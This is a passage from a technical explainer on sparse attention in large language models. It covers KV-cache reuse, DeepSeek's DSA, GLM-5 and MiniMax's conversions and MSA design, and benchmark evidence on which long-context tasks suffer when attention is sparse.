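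Counting multiplications also misses some of the work. Picking the 2,048 highest scores from a million requires no multiplication, yet in GLM-5.3 this step took nearly twice as long as the sparse attention that followed. Loading scattered data is slow too. Park and Hwu tested a server that received a very long prompt while generating text for other users. HISA, which loads runs of neighbouring keys, produced tokens 1.54 to 1.65 times as fast as a full scan. AttentionIndex was only 1.40 to 1.45 times as fast, although it finds the right tokens more often.

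Some gains disappear on a busy server. The Multi-layer Indexer limits the delay from scoring by doing it when the chip has spare memory bandwidth. With 64 short requests at once, there is no spare bandwidth and the speed-up disappears. Very long texts are less affected because only a few fit in memory together.

### Reused prompts

A software agent repeatedly sends a model nearly the same text, with a little more at the end each time. Servers therefore keep the KV cache of earlier requests on disk and skip the prefill for any beginning they have already processed. Sparse attention then saves prefill time only on the new text, and the resources needed to store and load caches matter more.

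Sliding windows make this reuse harder. With full attention, a stored cache works for any request that shares its beginning, wherever the two texts diverge. With windows, the server needs the 128 tokens before that point in every layer, and it may have deleted them. Keeping the window entries of all tokens would take about eight times as much space as V4's compressed entries. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three ways to handle this:

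- **Store everything.** The server recomputes nothing, but it writes a great deal of data to disk and each request reads only the last 128 tokens of it.
- **Store checkpoints.** The server saves one window at regular intervals and recomputes the tokens since the last one. With a checkpoint every 4,096 tokens, it would store 1/32 of the window entries and recompute about 2,000 tokens on average.
- **Store nothing.** The server rebuilds the windows from the compressed entries and the most recent tokens. As with V4.1's decoder, an exact result requires 128 tokens for every layer, or 61 × 128 = 7,808 for V4-Pro.

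In practice, DeepSeek stored V4's windows only at the end of each prompt and the end of each answer. They still took up nearly half of the disk cache because, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the disk kept its contents for more than 72 hours, while conversations need an old window for only a few minutes. Storing no windows would have freed that space, but recomputing them took too much computation.

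For V4.1, DeepSeek moved the windows from disk to a small pool of ordinary server memory, where they stay for minutes. If a window is missing, the server rebuilds it from only the last 128 tokens of the stored beginning, the same approximation that V4.1 uses for its decoder windows. DeepSeek calls this bounded replay. The long-range entries stay on disk. Because the disk no longer holds windows and the remaining entries are a quarter of their former size, the disk cache is about one eighth as large as V4's.

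The rebuilt windows depend on where the stored beginning of the prompt ends, so the same prompt can produce slightly different results when the server has stored more or less of it. DeepSeek reports that this barely affects answer quality.

A server must also store the search index or rebuild it when a prompt is sent again. Zhang and colleagues' software reuses the index for every stretch of text entirely within the stored beginning of the prompt and rebuilds the rest. Keeping old indexes for longer saves rebuilding time but takes memory that the server could use for other conversations.

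## What happened when developers replaced full attention in large models?

Three Chinese companies have replaced full attention in large commercial models and compared the results with full-attention versions. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) converted finished models to DSA and measured little or no loss of quality. MiniMax returned from linear attention to full attention in 2025, failed to build a good enough sliding-window hybrid, and switched to block selection in 2026.

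### DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp

DeepSeek set up its comparison with V3.1-Terminus to isolate the effect of DSA. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), the continued training used long texts with the same distribution as those used to train V3.1-Terminus, and post-training used the same methods and data. DeepSeek also published the scores on Hugging Face.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
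|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| HMMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
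| SWE Verified (software repair) | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Terminal-bench (command line) | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| SimpleQA (facts, with web search) | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |

The DSA model did better on seven tests and worse on six. Most of the differences are too small to mean much. The 2.5-point loss on HMMT is less than one of its 30 problems, and the 0.6-point loss on SWE Verified is three of its 500 tasks. Each model also comes from a single training run, and repeating a run with different random choices would shift the scores by an unknown amount. The 1.9-point loss on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss because it represents about 40 of more than 2,000 questions.

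DeepSeek attributes V3.2-Exp's lower scores on GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT to shorter reasoning. The model generated fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, and DeepSeek says the gap closes with versions saved earlier in training that generated about as many. It doesn't give scores for those versions or explain why the reasoning became shorter. If DSA caused the change during reinforcement learning, then DSA still lowered the scores, although a developer could probably fix this by encouraging longer reasoning.

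During about 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the two models' accuracy on BrowseComp and SWE Verified rose along nearly the same curve.

DeepSeek also used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. DeepSeek's two models had "closely matched" ratings on November 10, 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which doesn't give the numbers. Many of those conversations are probably short enough that DSA skips little or nothing.

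Outside testers measured performance on long texts, using questions that DeepSeek had not seen. V3.2-Exp in reasoning mode scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a difference of four questions out of 100. It also did consistently better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand long stories.

The main weakness of the comparison is that only V3.2-Exp had the continued training, almost a trillion tokens of long text. A stricter comparison would give V3.1-Terminus the same extra training with full attention. The existing scores show that the whole conversion caused little loss in quality, but they don't show how much of the result is due to DSA and how much to the extra training. DeepSeek said it was testing the model at scale in real use to find limitations of sparse attention.

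### GLM-5: the same method with far less retraining

Zhipu AI's conversion is a useful check because it used little extra training. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company started with a finished base model that could handle about 200,000 tokens. It trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, on about 2.8 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model with DSA on 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 47 times as many tokens in that second stage.

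The table compares the two base models on texts of 128,000 tokens. Unlike SQuAD, HotpotQA is a multi-hop task, with questions that require facts from more than one article.

| Test | Full attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Needles, several questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Needles, several values | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The gain of 6.3 points on SQuAD is larger than the loss of 3.3 on HotpotQA. But there were only four tests and no margins of error, so neither difference is strong evidence on its own. Zhipu AI also fine-tuned both models on the same data. It reports that they tied in training loss and on benchmarks, but gives no scores.

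Zhipu AI had also tried less compute-intensive layers in GLM-9B, an older model with 40 full-attention layers. Each version kept full attention in half of the layers and used either 4,096-token windows or linear attention in the other half. For the window versions, Zhipu either alternated the two kinds of layer or searched for the best layers to keep full. One linear version used an existing design called Gated DeltaNet, and the other used SimpleGDN, a simplified form that reuses the model's existing query, key and value weights.

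The researchers trained each version on 190 billion tokens, in texts of 64,000 tokens. In the table, RepoQA tests whether a model can find a function in a large body of code, and HELMET-ICL tests whether it can learn a task from many examples in the prompt.

| Version | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | RepoQA, 64K | RepoQA, 128K | HELMET-ICL, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 85.4 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
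| Windows, alternating | 65.9 | 44.9 | 50.3 | 39.3 | 63.5 |
| Windows, chosen by search | 83.7 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 56.2 | 74.8 |
| SimpleGDN | 81.8 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 81.8 |

Which layers kept full attention mattered more than the training. Before any training, the searched pattern scored 54.0 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, while the alternating pattern scored 6.5. After training on 190 billion tokens, the alternating version still scored lower than the searched version had before training. Yu and colleagues also found that performance depended on particular layers in a 4B model, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

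Part of the loss at 128,000 tokens may come from the training rather than the attention. The original GLM-9B had been fine-tuned for texts of that length, while the new versions were trained on texts half as long. At 64,000 tokens, the searched pattern lost only 1.6 points on RULER but 6.7 on RepoQA.

Zhipu AI tested DSA separately on a newer model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Training only the indexer, with the rest of the model frozen, lowered the model's RULER score with 128,000-token inputs from 79.2 to 71.4. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens raised it to 78.9. With 64,000-token inputs, the converted model scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

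*GLM-5* goes too far in calling DSA "lossless by construction" on the grounds that it discards no long-range information. DSA keeps every token in the cache, but each query attends to only 2,048 of them, and if the indexer misses a token, that layer's attention can't use it. The drop from 79.2 to 71.4 with the model frozen directly measures what the selection loses before the model adapts. The experiments do suggest that DSA is much easier to add to a finished model than windows are, although Zhipu AI tested the two on different models.

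### When top-k selection disturbs reinforcement learning

Zhipu AI ran into a problem that benchmark scores for a finished model would not reveal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more probable. Two programs share this work. A fast inference program writes the answers, and a training program then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the model. The adjustment depends on the ratio:

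ratio = probability in the training program / probability in the inference program

If the two programs run the same model, the ratio should be close to 1, though small numerical differences can move it. GLM-5's training ignored any token whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 2. For example, if the inference program gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the training program gave it 0.10, the ratio would be 0.33 and the model would learn nothing from that token.

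With DSA, the two programs can also select different sets of 2,048 tokens to attend to. The fast selection routines that Zhipu AI tried were non-deterministic, so the same scores could produce different selections. With these routines, the model's performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Its entropy also fell sharply, meaning its choice of words became much less varied.

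Models with many expert networks have a similar problem, because each token passes through only a few experts and the training and inference programs may choose different ones. The usual solution is to record the inference program's choices and repeat them during training. This is impractical for DSA because, with 2,048 selected tokens in each of 80 layers, the inference program would have to record about 164,000 positions for every token it writes.

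Zhipu AI switched instead to the standard selection function in PyTorch, a common programming library. This function is slightly slower, but it always gives the same result for the same input. Reinforcement learning worked well after the switch. The company also froze the indexer during reinforcement learning to save time and keep the selection stable.

Mistakes near the cutoff can therefore be harmful in reinforcement learning, which adds up millions of small discrepancies and can amplify them. Zhipu AI fixed the problem easily once it had found the cause, but a developer who didn't find it might have concluded that sparse attention was unsuitable for reasoning models.

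Both companies have kept sparse attention since. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) lists it in every DeepSeek flagship up to V4.1 and in Zhipu AI's models up to GLM-5.4.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax started with linear attention. Its reasoning model M1 has 456 billion parameters and one full-attention layer after every seven linear ones, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). In early tests for *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company compared the linear hybrid with hybrids that combined windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens with full attention in every eighth layer. The linear hybrid did better on every measure, most clearly on needle tests.

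But M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier linear hybrid, like smaller hybrids, had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MATH and LongBench, the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, however, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning.

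MiniMax then built tests for this weakness that took less compute to run, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. It did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that MiniMax had not thought to test.

MiniMax has not published the multi-hop scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the deficit was. The hybrid used linear attention, so its failure doesn't show that selecting tokens would fail in the same way. But the failure is a reason for caution about results from small models and standard benchmarks, which make up most of the evidence on sparse attention.

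Another reason was the software, which Sun describes as much less mature for linear and sparse attention than for full attention. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and MiniMax still had to work out how to reuse the stored beginnings of prompts and how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens at once.

### The failed window hybrid

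MiniMax also tried to convert M2 to a mixture of full and sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an extensive search, with continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The researchers varied the ratio of window layers to full layers, changed the position encoding, added sink tokens, and tried layers in which some heads used windows and others used full attention. Every version got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt.

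The table compares one hybrid with the full-attention model before fine-tuning. In the translation test, the model must translate a language with very few speakers, using a grammar book in the prompt.

| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER 32K, common words | 99.0 | 99.0 |
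| RULER 32K, several needles | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER 128K, common words | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER 128K, several needles | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The hybrid model does worse than the full-attention model at 128,000 tokens and in translation, where it must combine vocabulary and grammar rules from throughout a book. The two models score almost the same on MMLU, MATH and both 32,000-token tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the losses.

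After fine-tuning both models on the same kinds of task, MiniMax found mixed results on tests that fit within 32,000 tokens and clearly worse results for the hybrid on longer ones. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.3 | 72.7 | −2.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 | +4.1 |
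| SWE Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 | −4.5 |
| Terminal-bench | 26.7 | 23.8 | −2.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 32.8 | 28.7 | −4.1 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 | +5.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail service | 62.3 | 67.5 | +5.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom service | 32.5 | 21.0 | −11.5 |

Over all seven agent tests that MiniMax ran, the hybrid averaged 43.7 against 45.8 for full attention. These tests are noisy, though, and the hybrid gained about 5 points on two of them. The pretraining scores are stronger evidence because the drops there are larger and follow a clear pattern. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* doesn't give the hybrid's window length or layer ratio in these tables, so the hybrid is hard to compare with designs such as Gemma's or Xiaomi's.

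Sun's explanation is that M2 had already learned how to use distant text before MiniMax added the windows. Early in pretraining, some heads become retrieval heads, which fetch specific facts from far back, and others become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A window prevents these heads from attending to much of the text, and continued training can hardly shift their functions to other heads. Developers can look for the important heads and keep full attention in them, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all. MiniMax ruled out missing attention sinks as the cause.

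This fits Zhipu AI's results, where the choice of which layers kept full attention mattered a lot. It also reconciles the failure with the success of models trained with windows from the start. Sun himself recommends that readers interested in window hybrids look at Gemma and gpt-oss, particularly their performance on long texts.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

In June 2026, MiniMax released M3, which selects blocks of text with a method called MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA). M3 has about 428 billion parameters, uses about 23 billion of them per token, and has a context window of a million tokens. In its announcement, MiniMax explained that it made the change because agent tasks are getting longer, and full attention takes too much computation for very long contexts.

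MSA builds on grouped-query attention. In the model that *MiniMax Sparse Attention* uses for its main tests, 64 query heads form four groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. For each new token, MSA works as follows:

1. A small index branch scores every earlier token with a single dot product per group.
2. Each block of 128 tokens gets the score of its highest-scoring token.
3. Each group selects 16 blocks, always including the current one.
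4. The heads in the group attend to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 in all.

A DSA layer selects one set of tokens for all its heads. The four groups here share the current block but can each select 15 others, so together they can read up to 7,808 different tokens. Plots of the trained model show that the groups select different blocks in distant text, though they all tend to select recent blocks and the first one.

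The index branch is also much simpler than DSA's indexer. It needs 4 × 128 = 512 multiplications to score an earlier token, compared with 8,192 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Full attention with the same 64 heads needs 64 × (128 + 128) = 16,384 multiplications for each token it reads, so MSA can reduce the arithmetic by at most 32-fold. The average reduction over a text of a million tokens is 28.4-fold, and scoring accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining multiplications.

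As in DSA, the index branch learns to imitate the main attention, after a warm-up in which the model still uses full attention. In MiniMax's experiments on a 10B model, training sometimes diverged within a few hundred steps when the imitation loss could affect the rest of the model. Even when training stayed stable, scores on general tests gradually fell, probably because the loss pushed the model toward simpler attention that was easier to imitate. Blocking the loss's gradient from reaching the rest of the model, as DeepSeek does, solved both problems.

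Larger blocks did little harm in MSA. With the total number of selected tokens held constant, blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens gave RULER scores of 66.1, 65.3 and 64.6 at 32,000 tokens, while at 8,000 tokens the larger blocks scored higher. Block size mattered much more for MoBA, which represents each block by the average of its keys. MSA scores individual tokens first, so an important token's score isn't diluted by the rest of a large block.

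Large blocks also make prefill faster. Many tokens in a prompt select the same block, so MiniMax's software loads each block once for all the queries that selected it. By the paper's estimate, this allows about 85 operations for each byte the chip moves, compared with 16 if the software handled each query separately.

### The tests behind the switch

MiniMax compared MSA with full attention by training three models on 3 trillion tokens each. Each model had 109 billion parameters and used 6 billion of them for each token. One used full attention throughout. The second used MSA after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted to MSA over the last 400 billion.

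| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VisualWebBench (web page images) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

The model trained with MSA from the start beat the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 benchmarks in the full comparison, and the converted model beat it on 14. Training loss was almost identical throughout for the full-attention model and the one trained with MSA from the start. Reading less text seems unlikely to explain a 13-point gain on VisualWebBench, so some of the gains probably reflect chance differences between single training runs. Such differences could also hide small declines in quality, but a large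 general decline from MSA would have been visible.

The converted model then trained on another 140 billion tokens of long text. At 128,000 tokens, MSA attends to 1.6 percent of the text. At that length, the model scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks, against 46.5. It scored 2.2 points higher than full attention on the harder needle tests, but 1.4 points lower on the tests of frequent words and 2.1 points lower on HELMET tasks that involve ranking or using retrieved documents.

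MiniMax also compared MSA with sliding windows, using two 10B models that could read the same number of tokens. One used MSA, and the other always read the first block and the most recent text. The window model had higher perplexity on records of agent tasks throughout training. This shows that selecting by content is better than using a window alone, but not that MSA is better than a hybrid with some full-attention layers, which is what most developers who use windows build.

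These results are for base models, before post-training. This limitation matters because M2's window hybrid did worst on long agent tasks after fine-tuning. For agent tasks, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports only perplexity, which barely differs among the three models. The paper leaves reinforcement learning with MSA to future work and reports a remaining gap in long-text retrieval. The M3 announcement says that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in several experiments, but doesn't name the exceptions.

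The speed-ups are easier to establish. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports figures from a MiniMax executive that show M3 running 9.7 times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15.6 times as fast in decode at a million tokens. MiniMax says M3 uses one twentieth of M2's computation per token. But the two models differ in size and design, and M2 was built for at most 192,000 tokens, so comparing MSA with full attention that has the same heads is a better measure of what MSA itself contributes. In that comparison, on H800 chips, MSA was 14.2 times as fast in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decode.

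MiniMax has kept using sparse attention. Its next flagship, M4, came out in December 2026 with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to MiniMax. ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) lists sparse attention among the ways M4 keeps its running costs down.

### Why selection was easier to add than windows

The table covers trained models that developers converted from full attention. The last column gives the largest drop in score on any long-text test for which the developer published results.

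| Conversion | Extra training, in tokens | Largest loss on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus to DSA | 946 billion | none reported |
| GLM-5 to DSA | 23 billion | 3.3 (HotpotQA) |
| 109B model to MSA | 540 billion | 2.1 (retrieved documents) |
| GLM-9B to alternating windows | 190 billion | 30.4 (RULER) |
| GLM-9B to windows chosen by search | 190 billion | 14.7 (RepoQA) |
| M2 to a window hybrid | hundreds of billions or more | 18.0 (common words) |

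The difference probably arises because DSA lets each head reach any earlier token, so a finished model's retrieval heads can keep working as long as the indexer finds the right text. A sliding window cuts some heads off from all text outside it, and other heads have to learn to retrieve that text. The amount of retraining doesn't explain the difference, since GLM-5 adapted to DSA with 23 billion tokens, while M2's hybrids were still worse after many times that number.

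The developers did not all run the same tests, and M2's window hybrid faced some of the hardest. The window hybrid lost 15 to 18 points on translating from a grammar book, a task for which none of the three conversions to selection has a published score. The evidence is also weak on multi-hop questions. The problem with MiniMax's linear hybrid showed up on these questions, and HotpotQA was the only one of GLM-5's four long-text tests on which DSA did worse.

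## Which tasks suffer when attention is sparse, and why?

Sparse attention does little harm when an answer depends on a few tokens that stand out, but more when it depends on many similar facts, a chain of facts, or the whole text. The harm depends on how much attention weight the skipped tokens would have had and what their value vectors contain.

### How skipping tokens changes the output

For a single head, let ε be the share of its weight that full attention gives to the tokens a sparse method skips. The full output combines two weighted averages, one over the values the sparse method reads and one over the values it skips:

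full output = (1 − ε) · read + ε · skipped

Sparse attention applies the softmax only to the tokens it reads, so its output is just the first average. Subtracting gives the error:

full output − sparse output = ε · (skipped − read)

If no value vector is longer than R, the two averages are at most 2R apart, so the error is at most 2Rε. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) shows that this is the exact worst-case error for a selector that uses the keys but not the values. Such a selector minimizes this worst-case error by choosing the tokens with the largest weights, as top-k selection is meant to do.

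Suppose an attention head reads 2,000 tokens of a 100,000-token text. If 20 tokens hold 95 percent of the attention weight and the rest share 5 percent evenly, the head can read those 20 and 1,980 others. The skipped tokens' share of the weight, ε, is then 0.049, and the error is at most a tenth of R. If all tokens have nearly equal weights, any 2,000 of them hold only about 2 percent of the total, so ε is about 0.98 and the output could be completely wrong.

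The error in a sparse attention head's output depends on which tokens the head reads. Suppose a head measures how common a word is in a 100,000-token context by averaging a value of 1 for each of the word's 3,000 occurrences and 0 for every other token. Full attention returns 0.03. A random sample of 2,000 tokens would usually come within 0.004 of that. But if the occurrences score very slightly higher than the other tokens, top-k selection of 2,000 tokens selects only occurrences of the word, and the output is 1.

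### Four kinds of task

The table lists what each kind of sparse attention can miss. The last column is reasoning from the design, not a measured result.

| Task | Sliding window | Top-k selection | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | a fact outside the window | a fact that the selector ranks too low | the exact name or number |
| Find many facts | all but the recent ones | facts beyond the limit, or hard to tell apart | differences between neighbouring facts |
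| Link facts | links longer than the window | a middle fact that doesn't resemble the question | details that mattered only once the link was known |
| Aggregate over the text | everything but recent text | the many tokens with small weights | totals it never learned to keep |

Finding one fact in a long text requires attention to only a small part of it. Hwang tested Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 32,000 tokens, dividing the cache into pages of 16 tokens. While answering, each group of heads could read only the first page, the latest page and two others. The model found every hidden fact under this limit, but found none when it could read everything except the selected pages.

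Linking facts is harder because those in the middle of a chain may share no words with the question. In RULER's variable-tracking task, a question about the value 12345 resembles the statement X1 = 12345, but not X3 = X2. Errors also add up along the chain. A model that follows each link correctly 95 percent of the time gets four in a row right only 81 percent of the time.

The model can make some of these links during prefill, by looking back for X2 when it reads X3 = X2. Many experiments use full attention for the prompt and sparse attention only for the answer, so those links stay intact. They may underestimate how much linking suffers when attention is sparse for the prompt too.

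A sliding window can damage any of the four tasks if it stops a head from attending to distant tokens that the task depends on. *ConSA* (2026) examined a layer that its method consistently chose for sliding windows. Most heads in that layer spread their attention evenly or attended to nearby text, but a few focused sharply on distant tokens that the window would exclude.

### Methods imposed on finished models

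*The Sparse Frontier*, by Nawrot and colleagues, compares six sparse attention methods that need no training, three for prefill and three for decode. It tests them on nine tasks with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, using Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and skipping up to 95 percent of the attention computation.

| Task | Share skipped when losses become substantial |
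|---|---|
| Questions about one passage | little loss even at 95% |
| Several facts at once | 80–90% |
| Linking or aggregating | 50–67% with some methods |

An average over many tasks, or a test with only simple questions, would hide the losses in the last two rows.

No prefill method did best on every task. Vertical-Slash selects one set of distant tokens that all later tokens attend to, and each token also attends to tokens at certain fixed distances before it. This method was good at finding specific facts. Block-Sparse, which selects earlier blocks separately for each block of text, did better on several linking and aggregation tasks, which require different information for different parts of the text.

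During decoding, the most reliable method was Quest, which keeps the whole cache and selects pages again for each new token. For each page, Quest stores the smallest and largest values in each dimension of the keys and uses them to compute the highest score any token in the page could have. This estimate can be too high. With the query (1, 1), a page with the keys (3, 0) and (0, 3) gets an estimate of 6, although both tokens score only 3. Quest would rank this page above one in which every key is (2, 2) and every token scores 4. Quest did worst on random strings of symbols, whose keys are hard to tell apart.

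The models could skip a larger share of longer texts for the same loss in quality. When they read one twentieth of the text, they scored about 33 percent lower than with full attention at 16,000 tokens, but only 20 percent lower at 64,000. To keep the loss at 20 percent, they had to read about 1,600 tokens of the shorter text and 3,200 of the longer one. Nawrot and colleagues conclude that the number of selected tokens should grow with the length of the text, but more slowly. DSA reads at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is, although its training may make that limit less harmful.

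Imposing sparse attention on a model can be worthwhile despite these losses. At 128,000 tokens, a large Qwen model with sparse attention outperformed a smaller one with full attention using the same amount of compute.

### Why newer models seem more robust

In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses in recent models. They tested 20 models, mostly with an ideal selector that computes full attention and then keeps the tokens with the largest weights. On six hard RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from about 60 to 38 when it attended to one fiftieth of the text, while Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 3 points. Hybrid models' scores barely changed at any model size. Qwen3.5-27B needed only 16 to 32 selected tokens, plus 64 from the start of the text, to match its full-attention score.

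These results show how well sparse attention could work with a perfect selector, which no real server has. The models also processed the whole prompt with full attention. In Qwen3.5, most layers use linear attention, and these layers can carry information that the sparse layers skip.

Sparse attention with real selectors still does worse than full attention on some tasks. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on texts of about 512,000 tokens, with attention limited to one sixteenth of the text. The model's average RULER score stayed close to its score with full attention, but it lost the most on finding one needle among many similar ones. It did well at aggregation, perhaps because one sixteenth of the text is still about 32,000 tokens.

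Tasks that require linking facts can suffer even when selection is perfect. In *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026), the score on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts, fell from 26.7 to 22.5 when the model read only the 2% of the text with the largest attention weights. The score on HotpotQA, which requires shorter chains of facts, stayed at 34.8.

Average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely show such differences. In *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on 11 LongBench tasks. The model averaged 61.4 with full attention. When it read only about 5 percent of each text, it averaged 61.8 with their selector and 60.9 with Quest.

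### Aggregation needs a representative sample

If top-k selection fails at counting because it reads a biased sample, random sampling should do better. Li tested this on three trained models in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026). The method always reads tokens whose weight is above a threshold and samples the others with a probability proportional to their weight. A token with a hundredth of the threshold weight has a 1 percent chance of being selected, and if it is, its contribution is multiplied by 100. The estimates of the weighted sums are therefore correct on average, even though the head reads few tokens.

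The table gives scores on RULER's common-words task at 32,000 tokens. Top-k selection used the true attention weights, and both sparse methods read the same number of tokens in every head.

| Model | Full attention | Top-k | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 34.4 | 74.4 |

Joshi and colleagues found that top-k selection raised perplexity on a set of books by 5 to 12 percent, while sampling changed it by less than 0.1 percent. They also found that a selector with a random component restored most of what small models lost with top-k selection.

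DSA selects tokens by score instead of sampling them, but a model trained with sparse attention could learn to count in stages. Some tokens could collect counts from different parts of the text in one layer, and a later token could add them up in the next. With 2,048 tokens per selection, two layers can in principle cover 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4 million tokens. A model trained only with full attention would not have needed to learn this. Training with sparse attention may explain why MiniMax's 109B model lost so little on frequent-word tests after it was converted to block selection.

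### Indexers on frozen models

A developer can also train only the indexer, a middle option between imposing a hand-made rule and training the whole model. Dai and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and their indexer did nearly as well as perfect selection when measured by perplexity. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, perfect selection of 2,048 tokens raised perplexity by 1.0 percent. The indexer found 73 percent of the same tokens and raised perplexity by 1.2 percent.

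But on seven needle tasks at the same length, the average score fell from 59.9 to 52.7. Another indexer, trained with less compute on short texts, had almost the same perplexity and average score as the first, but it scored 23 instead of 36 on the task that asks for four values stored under one key. Perplexity therefore didn't reflect the loss in retrieval or the difference between the two indexers in finding several facts.

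Training the main model as well can recover nearly all of such a loss, as it did in GLM-4.7-Flash. When fully trained models still do worse, some of the losses are on the same kinds of task, such as HotpotQA for GLM-5. MiniMax's linear-attention hybrid, which didn't select tokens, also did worse on multi-hop tasks.

Levy also measured how quickly indexers in frozen Llama 3 models change their selections, but gave no task scores. While a model generated 50 tokens, each layer read about five times as many different tokens as one selection holds. On average, a token stayed selected for fewer than two steps in a row. This turnover probably helps explain why Nawrot and colleagues found that methods that discard tokens did worse than Quest overall.

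### Do errors build up in long answers?

A reasoning model may generate tens of thousands of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. If sparse attention caused an error that ruined the answer at one token in 100,000, then 22 percent of 25,000-token answers would fail. But most small errors don't change which token the model generates, and a reasoning model can correct some of its mistakes.

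In models that are already trained, accuracy depends on the selector and on how many tokens the model can read. Hwang tested Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME contest, with answers of up to 38,912 tokens. When the model could read only 64 tokens per step, it solved none of the problems, even with exact page scores, although it still solved 56 percent of the easier MATH-500 problems. With 512 tokens and Hwang's more detailed page summaries, it matched full attention on AIME. With Quest, it solved none of the AIME problems at 512 tokens and 33 percent at 2,048, compared with 66 percent when it used Hwang's method at the larger limit.

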